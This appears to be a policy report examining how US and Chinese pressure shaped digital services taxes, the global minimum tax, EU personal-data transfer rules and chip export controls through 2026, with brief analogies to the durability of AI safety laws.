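In October 2021, 137 countries agreed on a plan to replace national digital services taxes. It would have let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers were. According to *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (Moroses, 2026), that share was 25% of profits above a 10% margin, for roughly the top 100 multinationals outside finance and mining. For example, a company with $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit would have $20 billion above the margin, so its customers' countries could tax $5 billion. To benefit, a country would have had to give up its own digital tax.

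The United States then agreed to drop its tariffs on the seven governments it had threatened, and they promised to remove their taxes once the global plan took effect. Most could keep collecting the taxes until then, with some of the payments counting toward companies' future tax bills. USTR kept the option of further action if a country failed to carry out its side, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

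The global plan never took effect. The truce with the five European countries was extended once and expired on June 30, 2024. Trump disowned the global agreement when he returned to office in January 2025. In December 2025, Britain was still aiming for a replacement by 2027, three years later than first planned, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025). A month later, Moroses described the project as indefinitely stalled.

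The governments therefore gave up little by promising to remove the taxes. The promise lifted the tariff threat for more than three years, and they kept the revenue. In November 2025, HM Treasury (2025) was still making the same promise to remove Britain's tax once an appropriate global solution was in place.

### Canada's reversal in June 2025

Canada announced its tax in 2020 and waited for the global plan before legislating. Parliament passed the law in 2024. It covered companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and at least C$20 million from Canadian digital services, and charged them 3% of that Canadian revenue above C$20 million. A company earning C$520 million a year from Canadian users would owe C$15 million a year. The tax applied retroactively from January 2022, so this company's first payment would cover three years and come to C$45 million.

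The Biden administration also objected, requesting formal consultations under the North American trade agreement on August 30, 2024 (Johnson 2024, *Canada’s Digital Services Tax is in US Crosshairs*). Canada kept the tax. In January 2025 and again that June, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist warned that revenue could run into the billions and that Canada was betting that the United States was bluffing about retaliation (Geist 2025, *Ignoring the Warning Signs*).

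The reversal took ten days:

- **June 19.** After talks at the G7 summit in Alberta, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the two countries would try to reach a trade deal within 30 days. His finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said that Canada was "going ahead" with the tax.
- **June 27.** Trump broke off the talks, called the tax "a direct and blatant attack on our country" and promised to set a new tariff on Canada within seven days. His treasury secretary said a Section 301 investigation was coming. American companies faced a first bill of about US$2 billion, according to Gillies (2025), in *U.S. trade talks resume after Canada rescinds tech tax*. Ottawa was still prepared to proceed, though The Logic, a Canadian business outlet, reported that Canadian business groups opposed the tax too.
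- **June 29.** Carney and Trump spoke by phone. That evening Canada canceled the collection and promised a bill to repeal the law.
- **June 30.** The payment deadline passed without a collection, and the two governments went back to negotiating, with a target date of July 21.

Canada's case passes the three tests of cause more clearly than any other. Washington's demand came first, and Canada did exactly what was demanded. There was domestic opposition to the tax, but it already existed on June 19, when Champagne said the tax would go ahead. The government gave its own reason in Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025). On the outcome scale, the tax counts as unenforced from June 29, with repeal promised.

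Canada got little in return. The July date passed without a deal. In October 2025 a limited agreement on some US tariffs on particular industries looked close, but Trump froze the talks over an Ontario-funded advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan criticizing tariffs. In July 2026 the United States declined to renew the North American trade agreement, which now continues under annual reviews. CP24's *Trump administration won’t give Canada credit for concessions* (2026) quotes US Trade Representative Greer as saying, about the digital tax and a streaming rule that Canada had also softened, that countries "don't really get credit for doing something bad and then undoing it."

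Another round of talks failed on August 21, 2026. The United States then imposed new tariffs on about $20 billion of goods, or 5.5% of Canada's exports to the United States (Digital Journal, *Trump tariffs heap up as Canada tries to curb US reliance*, 2026). Carney promised to match them "dollar for dollar" (Digital Journal, *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs*, 2026).

The concession did spare Canada the new tariff that Trump had threatened to set within a week. Greer also has a reason to play down past concessions while he is asking for more. But Canada gave up its tax just to get back into talks, before the United States had committed to anything. The political scientist Daniel Béland said at the time that the move might have become necessary later in the negotiations, and that Carney had made it simply to restart them. Moroses found tax lawyers who expect other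 countries to trade their digital taxes for a broad agreement, which a government can do only if it still has the tax when the final bargaining starts.

### India, Pakistan and Brazil

India repealed both of its digital levies. It ended the 2% levy on foreign online sellers in 2024, months before Trump's return, and the 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with Washington. American pressure probably contributed to both repeals, since USTR had found the 2% levy actionable in 2021 and India had agreed to a truce with the United States, but how much it contributed is unknown. Tariff threats alone don't easily explain the timing of the first repeal, and India had always presented the levies as temporary.

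Pakistan's 5% tax on foreign digital sellers took effect at the start of July 2025. Pakistan suspended it before the end of the month, as it closed a trade deal with the United States, and left the law on the books but unenforced. The suspension closely matched American demands. Pakistan had adopted the tax only weeks earlier, so it is unlikely to have changed its mind for domestic reasons.

Giardini reports that Brazil delayed its bill because of trade negotiations and introduced it in July 2025. That same month, USTR opened the case against Brazil that led to a 25% tariff a year later. Delaying the bill doesn't seem to have protected Brazil, but the case covered so many subjects that the tax bill may have made no difference.

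### The European taxes and the threats of 2026

Canada's retreat put pressure on Britain, which had charged a 2% digital services tax since 2020. The US wanted Britain to drop the tax during trade talks in early 2025, and Keir Starmer's government considered changing it, but the May 2025 trade deal left it unchanged. On the day Canada's payments would have been due, an unnamed source told Bloomberg Tax that Britain was no longer considering changes (*UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure*, 2025).

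France kept its 3% tax but gave up plans to raise it. Its parliament voted for an increase in October 2025, American officials threatened retaliation, and the government reportedly left the increase out of the 2026 budget. Looking only at the existing tax would miss this concession. Foreign pressure is a plausible cause, but a minority government trying to pass a budget also had its own reasons to avoid a new dispute, so it is impossible to tell how much the American threats mattered.

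In 2026 the threats grew much larger:

- On April 23 Trump promised a "big tariff" on Britain unless it dropped its tax. The Treasury called the tax fair and proportionate the next day, in Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026).
- On June 15 he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne. President Emmanuel Macron refused to give in, according to Xinhua's *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes* (2026), and said that Europe had just concluded a tariff agreement and needed stability.
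- On June 26 he threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax. He said it would override existing trade deals.

The wine threat targeted a vulnerable French export. The United States bought 21% of France's wine and spirits exports in 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax* (2026), and French officials had spent a year lobbying for a zero tariff on them. But France had faced the same threat in 2019, and the United States had later scaled it back.

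The June 26 threat came a day after the EU gave final approval to its own trade deal with Washington, which caps most tariffs on its exports at 15%. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) presents the threat as a warning to every country that keeps such a tax. But Trump wrote of European countries that were "close to actually doing this" and said the tariff would follow "if they proceed", which suggests he chiefly meant new taxes. Many governments could be affected, since about half of the European members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that hosted the global tax talks, have proposed, announced or adopted one, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group cited in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

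Trump had no obvious way to carry out the threat immediately. Because the courts had struck down his emergency tariffs, he would probably have needed a Section 301 investigation first, and a 100% tariff on everything a country sells would be hard to defend as a proportionate response to a 2% or 3% tax on a few dozen companies. EU goods did face a new tariff in July, but it was the much smaller one over forced labor.

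Britain has moved furthest since then. In August Greer said the tariff threats were "not a bluff". Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that by August 19 Andy Burnham's new government had signaled it might reconsider the tax. A month later the tax was still in force, and Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), an open letter from more than 20 campaign groups, urged Burnham to extend it to AI companies.

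Britain's tax raised over £800 million in 2024–25, which gives a rough figure for V, the rule's yearly value in the bargaining condition. Suppose a 100% tariff would cost Britain £16 billion a year, a number invented for illustration. A 5% chance of the tariff would then mean an expected loss of £800 million a year, about what the tax raises. Ministers who keep the tax must think the tariff is less likely than that, or care a lot about not being seen to yield. Sandy Bhogal, a tax lawyer at Gibson Dunn, told Moroses that Britain would be reluctant to lose the money but would never let the tax block a comprehensive trade deal.

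Other European countries have not reduced their digital services taxes under the threats. The campaigners' letter implies that Austria and Spain still charge higher rates than Britain. It lists Italy among the countries that have raised or broadened their taxes, and France and Poland among those considering it. The letter doesn't date Italy's change, which may predate the 2026 threats. According to Giardini, Turkey's tax was still in force in December 2025.

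### How many of the taxes survived

The table covers the seven countries threatened in the first round and the three that came under pressure before collecting any tax. "Survived" means the country kept its existing tax or went ahead with its planned one on schedule.

| Country | Status when pressure began | Threat or pressure | Result | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Collecting | Tariffs announced 2021; general threat of June 2026 | Held | September 2026 |
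| France | Collecting | Tariffs announced 2020; wine threat of June 2026 | Held | September 2026 |
| India | Collecting | Tariffs announced 2021; trade talks of 2025 | Repealed | April 2025 |
| Italy | Collecting | Tariffs announced 2021; general threat of June 2026 | Tightened | September 2026 |
| Spain | Collecting | Tariffs announced 2021; general threat of June 2026 | Held | September 2026 |
| Turkey | Collecting | Tariffs announced 2021 | Held | December 2025 |
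| United Kingdom | Collecting | Tariffs announced 2021; threats of April and August 2026 | Held | September 2026 |
| Canada | In force, first payment not yet due | Talks broken off and new tariff threatened, June 2025 | Left unenforced | June 2025 |
| Pakistan | In force for less than a month | Trade talks of 2025 | Left unenforced | July 2025 |
| Brazil | Planned | Trade talks of 2025 | Delayed | July 2025 |

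Among the taxes already collecting revenue, 6 of 7 survived, or 86%. Among those not yet collecting, 0 of 3 did.

If collecting the tax made no difference and the six survivors were distributed at random among the ten countries, the chance that all six would be among the seven collectors is 7 in 210, or about 3%. Reclassifying a single country weakens this evidence. Brazil did eventually introduce its bill, and if it counts as a survivor, the survival rate among non-collectors is 1 of 3 and the chance of a gap at least this wide rises to 18%. If Britain drops its tax, the rate among collectors falls to 5 of 7, or 71%. Counting India's two levies separately would instead make that rate 6 of 8, or 75%.

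The ten cases are also not independent. Austria, France, Italy and Spain belong to the EU, which negotiates trade as a bloc, so their results are closer to one case than four. Besides the difference in timing, Canada sells far more to the United States relative to its economy than they do, and the older Section 301 cases suggest that this alone would make it likely to yield. The count also leaves out plans that governments quietly dropped, and including them would make the record of uncollected taxes look worse.

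Still, a tax that is already being collected is likely to be harder to remove, because the finance ministry would have to replace the revenue in its budget and companies have already built the payments into their prices and accounts. Canada gave up these advantages by making three years of tax due on a single date. This also meant that American companies stood to save US$2 billion if the tax was dropped before then, and it gave Trump a date on which to act.

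An AI safety duty adopted a year or two before it takes effect resembles Canada's tax more than Britain's. Once the duty applies, companies will have spent money on complying and officials will have jobs enforcing it, which should help it survive. But it still won't raise revenue, and revenue is probably what has protected the European taxes most.

### The exemption from the global minimum tax

The second half of the 2021 agreement was a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals in each country where they operate. Unlike the plan to replace digital taxes, this half took effect in many countries, including Britain and the EU's members, but American pressure still narrowed it.

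The rules top up the tax on a group's profits in each country to 15%. If a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%, that country can collect the missing $10 million itself. If it doesn't, the group's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group does business can. American companies objected most to the last step, because it let foreign governments tax profits earned outside their borders.

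In 2025 Congress considered a measure to raise taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it judged unfair, including digital services taxes and this part of the minimum tax. On June 28, 2025, the day before Canada's retreat, the G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the second and third steps of the minimum tax, and Congress dropped the measure. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Countries can still charge a top-up tax on the profits that American companies earn within their borders.

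The US exemption costs Britain about £600 million a year, according to the public accounts committee, the MPs who examine government spending, as reported in Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption*. That leaves £1.6 billion in revenue, so the exemption removes about 27% of what the tax would have raised.

The case passes all three tests of cause. The threat came first, the exemption gave American companies what Washington had asked for, and no European government had a domestic reason to favor foreign competitors. The multilateral setting may even have made yielding easier, because ministers could present the exemption as a compromise among many countries, whereas a government that repeals its own digital tax has to give way alone. The G7 agreement left the digital taxes for later talks, and most of them stayed in place after it.

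The US government argues that American multinationals already pay an American minimum tax on their foreign profits. It says that adding the global minimum tax would tax the same income twice and let other governments cancel tax breaks that Congress chose to give. Critics reply that the two taxes are not equivalent, because the American one averages a company's foreign taxes across countries. A company that earns $100 million in a tax haven at 0% and $100 million elsewhere at 30% has paid 15% on average, so it owes little or nothing more under the American rules. The global rules apply the minimum to each country separately, so a European company with the same profits would owe another $15 million on what it earned in the haven.

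## Did European limits on sending personal data to the United States hold?

The limits have been part of EU law since 1995, but they have rarely stopped data from reaching the United States. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has twice annulled arrangements that let companies send data there freely. Both times the European Commission approved a replacement, and in the meantime regulators fined a few companies but let most transfers continue. Tariff threats, which dominated the disputes over digital taxes, played little part in this one. American officials lobbied and negotiated to keep data moving, and many European companies wanted the same.

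### The rule, and why the United States has trouble meeting it

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 law in 2018, a company has two main ways to send personal data abroad. The easier one is available if the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision, a finding that the other country protects personal data well enough for data to go there freely. Otherwise the company usually relies on standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms written by the Commission that oblige the recipient to protect the data. The GDPR also allows plainly necessary transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel.

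A country's data protection is adequate only if it is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. According to lawyer Thomas Helbing's summary of the case law, *CJEU, judgment of 6 October 2015, C-362/14, Schrems (Safe Harbor)*, this standard also covers what the country's own authorities may do with the data and whether people can challenge those authorities in court.

American surveillance law makes that hard to show. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American phone, email and cloud companies. A court approved the general procedures once a year, but the agencies didn't need a court order for each person, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to an official estimate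 cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs other collection, including from cables outside the United States.

An adequacy decision also limits what regulators can do. In *Schrems* (2015), the CJEU held that such a decision binds every national data protection regulator until the court annuls it. A regulator that doubts the decision can investigate a complaint and go to a national court, which can refer the question to the CJEU, but the regulator cannot block transfers in the meantime. The Commission can therefore suspend most enforcement against transfers to a country by finding its protection adequate, though one persistent complainant can start the process that overturns the finding.

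### Three arrangements and two annulments

**Safe Harbour, 2000–2015.** American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could act against those that broke the promise. The European Commission accepted this as adequate protection for personal data in July 2000, although American national security requirements overrode the principles.

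In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. The European Commission began a review but took no immediate legal action, according to *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust* (Azoulai, 2016). That November the Commission called data transfers an "important and necessary element of the transatlantic relationship", in a paper quoted in the advocate general's opinion in *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (CJEU, 2015). Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers. The regulator rejected the complaint as unfounded, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate.

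Schrems went to court, and in October 2015 the CJEU annulled Safe Harbour. It held that general access to the content of people's communications violates the core of the right to privacy, and that people must have some legal remedy. It also told the Commission to keep its adequacy decisions under review.

**Privacy Shield, 2016–2020.** The main American addition was an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The United States also cited a directive on foreign surveillance that President Barack Obama had issued in January 2014, before the ruling. It did not change Section 702. The Commission accepted the package in July 2016.

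Four years later, in Schrems II, the CJEU (2020) annulled that decision too. It found that surveillance under Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 went beyond what was strictly necessary, that Obama's directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court, and that the Ombudsperson was no substitute for a court. The annulment took effect immediately. The court upheld standard contractual clauses, but companies using them had to check whether the law of the destination country allowed the recipient to comply with them. Regulators had to suspend transfers if it did not and no other safeguard could adequately protect the data.

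**Data Privacy Framework, since 2023.** President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14086, of October 2022, limited signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate to a set of listed aims. It also created a two-stage complaint procedure in which an official in the intelligence directorate investigates first, and a new Data Protection Review Court can then review the result and issue decisions that bind the agencies. The Commission found this adequate in July 2023. A year later, it concluded that the American authorities had put the framework's main elements in place and recommended some improvements (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*).

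Safe Harbour offered Europeans no protection against surveillance, the Privacy Shield offered an official who could not bind the intelligence agencies, and the 2023 framework offers a review court that can. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, understates this change in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, which describes the 2023 framework as largely a copy of the two earlier arrangements. However, Congress has never written these protections into law. The review court is part of the Justice Department, and a president can change or revoke the order that created it.

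### The Latombe case and the pending appeal

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization. Schrems had reached the CJEU through the Irish courts, but Latombe sued directly, so he also had to show that the decision affected him personally (EU Law Analysis, 2025).

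The General Court dismissed Latombe's case on September 3, 2025. It ruled against him on the substance without deciding whether he was entitled to sue, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. The court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider anything Donald Trump had done since returning to office.

Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. The CJEU's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States and Ireland as parties alongside the Commission. Both countries had defended the Commission's decision in the lower court. By July 2026 the court had also let Microsoft take part on the Commission's side (ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026)).

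The appeal was still awaiting a ruling on November 19, 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). By then, more than 3,700 organizations were taking part in the framework. If the CJEU also looks only at 2023, it could rule against Latombe without considering anything that has happened since. Schrems has said he is preparing a separate challenge based on the newer events, but he had not filed it by November 19.

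### What regulators did between the rulings

After the first annulment, European regulators gave companies and governments until the end of January 2016 to find a solution. Most companies switched to standard contractual clauses. In June 2016 the Hamburg regulator fined Adobe, Punica and Unilever a total of €28,000 for switching too late.

Regulators did more during the second gap, which lasted three years. In August 2020 noyb filed 101 complaints about websites that sent visitors' data to Google and Facebook. In 2022 the Austrian, French and Italian regulators each found that a website using Google Analytics, a tool for measuring web traffic, had transferred data illegally. Some sites dropped or reconfigured the tool as a result, but most of the decisions carried no fine.

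The largest penalty came in May 2023, almost ten years after Schrems's original complaint. The Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers to the United States within about five months. The regulator had proposed only the suspension, but its counterparts in other countries insisted on the fine. The fine was roughly 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, against a legal maximum of 4%. The Data Privacy Framework took effect in July, before the suspension deadline, so Facebook could keep sending data.

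Two later cases concerned the same gap. In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States for more than two years without a valid legal basis. In January 2025 the General Court held the Commission itself liable (Wery, 2025, *L'arroseur arrosé*). A "sign in with Facebook" button on a Commission website had sent data to the United States, and the court awarded one visitor €400.

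The Meta and Uber fines, almost €1.5 billion in total, show that the limits had some force for large companies. But regulators acted against few companies, took years to do so, and never interrupted the main flow of data. Most companies kept using standard contractual clauses and assessed American law themselves, although the CJEU had just found that law incompatible with EU rights.

### The clause on foreign surveillance requests

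American pressure had a more direct effect on the GDPR before the Commission proposed it. A draft that leaked in late 2011 would have required companies to notify a European regulator and get its permission before obeying a foreign court or authority's order to hand over personal data. An American cloud provider that received a surveillance order for a European's email would have faced conflicting legal duties.

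In December 2011 American officials circulated an informal note in Brussels criticizing the draft, partly because they said it would obstruct cooperation between regulators and between police forces. The proposal that the Commission published in January 2012 omitted the article and mentioned the problem only in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force. The Financial Times reported in June 2013, a week after the first Snowden stories, that the Commission had dropped the article after lobbying from Washington.

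The European Parliament's civil liberties committee put it back that October, including the duty to get permission. The final law, the GDPR, adopted in 2016, kept about half of it. Under Article 48, a foreign order to hand over data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The final law dropped the duty to notify a regulator and get permission, and Article 48 leaves companies free to use the GDPR's other grounds for transferring data.

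This case counts as "narrowed" on the outcome scale. It passes the first two tests of cause, because the Americans objected before the Commission acted and the Commission removed what they objected to. The third test is harder to apply, because other Commission departments had also criticized the leaked draft and companies operating on both sides of the Atlantic had good reason to fear conflicting orders. American lobbying is still the most likely explanation for why the Commission dropped this article but kept most of an ambitious draft.

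The Snowden disclosures probably explain why the rule partly returned. Within weeks, they raised the rule's political value (V in the bargaining condition) by making European voters care about the issue. Without the disclosures, Parliament might never have reopened a concession that few people had noticed.

### Strain on the framework since 2025

The Commission's 2023 finding relied on several American institutions staying independent of the president. One was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat agency that reviews surveillance programs. Under the framework, the board also advises on appointments to the Data Protection Review Court and checks how complaints are handled. EPIC, an American privacy group, describes the board as almost the only overseer of the complaint process.

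In January 2025 Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it with one member and no quorum. Two of them sued. A district court held their removal unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July (D.C. Circuit (2025)) and later put the case on hold. One of the two, Travis LeBlanc, told Just Security that European confidence in the framework had depended substantially on the board's independent reports. The board still publishes, and PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a 2026 staff report that supports Section 702 and a July meeting between the remaining member, Beth Williams, and the responsible EU commissioner, Michael McGrath.

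The Supreme Court went further on June 29, 2026, holding in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss members of the FTC at will. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. A month after the ruling, Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection regulators, wrote to McGrath (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). She pointed out that the Commission's decision expressly relied on FTC members' protection from dismissal, and asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework.

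Officials on both sides play this down. At a privacy conference that Duball covered, Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said the FTC can and must still enforce the companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall, who works on data flows at the Commission, said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and leaves government access to data largely unaffected.

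Scholars disagree about whether the ruling also weakens the Data Protection Review Court. Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, argue that it does not, because the Supreme Court struck down a limit that Congress had placed on the president, whereas the review court's independence rests on limits that the executive placed on itself. But that independence is fragile, since a later executive order can remove those limits. The law firm Skadden, in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), considers the Commission unlikely to withdraw its adequacy decision, given how often it has found US protections adequate despite objections from regulators and judges.

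The surveillance law, Section 702, expired on June 12, 2026, because Congress could not agree on renewing it. The disagreement had nothing to do with Europe. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March, and the law lets existing approvals run to the end of their term. The Brennan Center, an American legal research group, calculates that this term ends in March 2027.

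After that, if Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would remove a large part of what the CJEU objected to in 2020. But inaction is not the most likely outcome. Senior members of both parties want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, and some hope to attach it to the annual defense bill (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The main reform under discussion, a warrant requirement for searching the collected data, would protect only Americans. Two Republican committee chairs have also asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

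American diplomacy on data rules has become more assertive over the same period. On February 18, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable instructing diplomats to lobby against foreign limits on how American companies handle data, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24, *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). Rubio argued that such limits raise costs, restrict AI and cloud services and help governments censor. He cited the GDPR as an example of "unnecessarily burdensome" rules. He also told diplomats to track new proposals and promote a rival set of privacy standards that the United States had established with Japan, Canada and other partners.

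The report mentions no penalty for countries that refuse. The cable may matter more for governments still drafting data rules than for the EU, whose data already flows to the United States. Indonesia and Argentina, for instance, agreed in trade deals to recognize American data protection as adequate.

### Courts or executives?

One reading of this history is that the courts kept the rule alive. The other is that the Commission and successive American administrations kept the data moving, and the rule held mainly on paper. The dates allow a rough test:

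| Period | Commission decision in force | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 to October 2015 | Safe Harbour | 15.2 | Annulled |
| October 2015 to July 2016 | None | 0.8 | |
| July 2016 to July 2020 | Privacy Shield | 4.0 | Annulled |
| July 2020 to July 2023 | None | 3.0 | |
| July 2023 to December 2026 | Data Privacy Framework | 3.4 | In force, appeal pending |

Data could flow freely for 22.6 of these 26.4 years, or 86% of the time. For 19.2 years, or 73% of the time, it flowed under decisions that the CJEU later found invalid. The court's rulings came years after the Commission's mistakes and didn't bring back data that had already left. The second reading is clearly the better description of what happened to Europeans' data.

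The courts still secured changes that the Commission probably would not have secured on its own. The Commission had been reviewing Safe Harbour for almost two years when the judges annulled it. The United States created the Ombudsperson after the first annulment and the review court after the second, so the prospect of losing legal certainty over data transfers led it to change its rules twice. Both times, European pressure on the United States was more effective than American pressure on Europe.

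It is harder to say why the Commission kept accepting less than the judges required. American governments asked for each new decision and got what they wanted. But European companies that use American cloud services asked for the same decisions, and the Commission had its own interest in trade. The third test is inconclusive because foreign pressure can't be separated from domestic demand.

As of December 2026, the legal limit on transfers counts as having held. Neither government had to amend it, because the Commission could declare it satisfied. An AI law that recognized foreign safety tests could be declared satisfied in the same way. It might also be harder to defend in court, because a duty to test models protects the public at large and may leave no individual able to bring a challenge as Schrems did.

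## What do export controls show about pressure from both allies and rivals?

Foreign pressure has tightened technology controls as well as loosened them. The United States got the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and helped push Britain into banning Huawei from its 5G networks. China used its own controls on rare earths to make the United States suspend a rule issued about six weeks earlier. The United States has repeatedly tightened and loosened its limits on AI chips since 2025, but more because of corporate lobbying and changes of strategy in Washington than because of foreign pressure.

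### How Washington brought in the Netherlands and Japan

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. It also dominates the market for older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. So the United States could not keep these machines out of China by restricting American companies alone.

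American pressure on the Netherlands began after the Dutch government licensed ASML in 2018 to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials objected, and the Dutch government did not renew the license when it expired in 2019. In October 2022 the United States barred its own companies from supplying China's advanced chip factories, and American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals would take the business. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines in September.

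Washington's legal authority over foreign machines rested on the American parts inside them. A foreign product bound for China generally falls under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Commerce Department had checked ASML's most advanced machine against this threshold and found it below. But Washington sets the threshold, and in October 2023 it cut the figure to zero for some older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. Eleven months later the Dutch government put two of those models on its own control list, so that ASML would apply to The Hague for licenses instead of Washington. In December 2024 the United States claimed authority over much more foreign equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

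This offer made yielding politically easier because a government could keep authority over its own companies by adopting the rule, rather than risk losing that authority to the United States by refusing.

The two allies still did less than Washington wanted. In 2022 American officials had reportedly asked for an end to sales of older immersion machines too. The Dutch rule at first left out most of those older machines. It also required licenses instead of banning sales, and it let ASML keep servicing machines in China. ASML's sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up.

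Members of Congress are now trying to close the gap with a bipartisan bill, the MATCH Act. It would stop ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Allies would get 150 days to align their own controls (EconoTimes 2026, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*). In November 2026 the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), citing sovereignty as well as economic risk (IO+ 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*).

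The 2023 controls meet all three tests of causation. The American demand came first, and the new rules partly matched it. Dutch security officials had their own concerns about Chinese espionage, but the strongest domestic lobby, the equipment makers, wanted to keep selling. In the personal data disputes, by contrast, European companies wanted the same thing as the US government.

### Britain's reversal on Huawei

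In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. The Trump administration had lobbied hard against this and warned that it might share less intelligence with Britain. In May the United States began requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get a license before using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that Huawei would have to switch to parts the agency could not vouch for. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove existing Huawei 5G equipment by 2027.

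The American threat over intelligence sharing had failed, but the sanction on chips changed the facts on which British officials had based their decision. Domestic politics and worsening relations with China over Hong Kong also mattered. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei. The sanction best explains the timing, though the government might have lost a later vote anyway.

### Rare earths and the suspended subsidiary rule

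Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven of them, causing shortages that threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). In May, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in early July, after China agreed to resume rare earth exports.

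The larger exchange concerned a rule on subsidiaries. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that need a license to receive American technology. A listed company could get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 30, 2025, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a rule that automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed ones.

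China answered nine days later. It added five more rare earths to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. In November the United States suspended the subsidiary rule and China suspended its October controls, each for a year. The truce also included lower American tariffs, Chinese purchases of soybeans and a Chinese crackdown on fentanyl ingredients.

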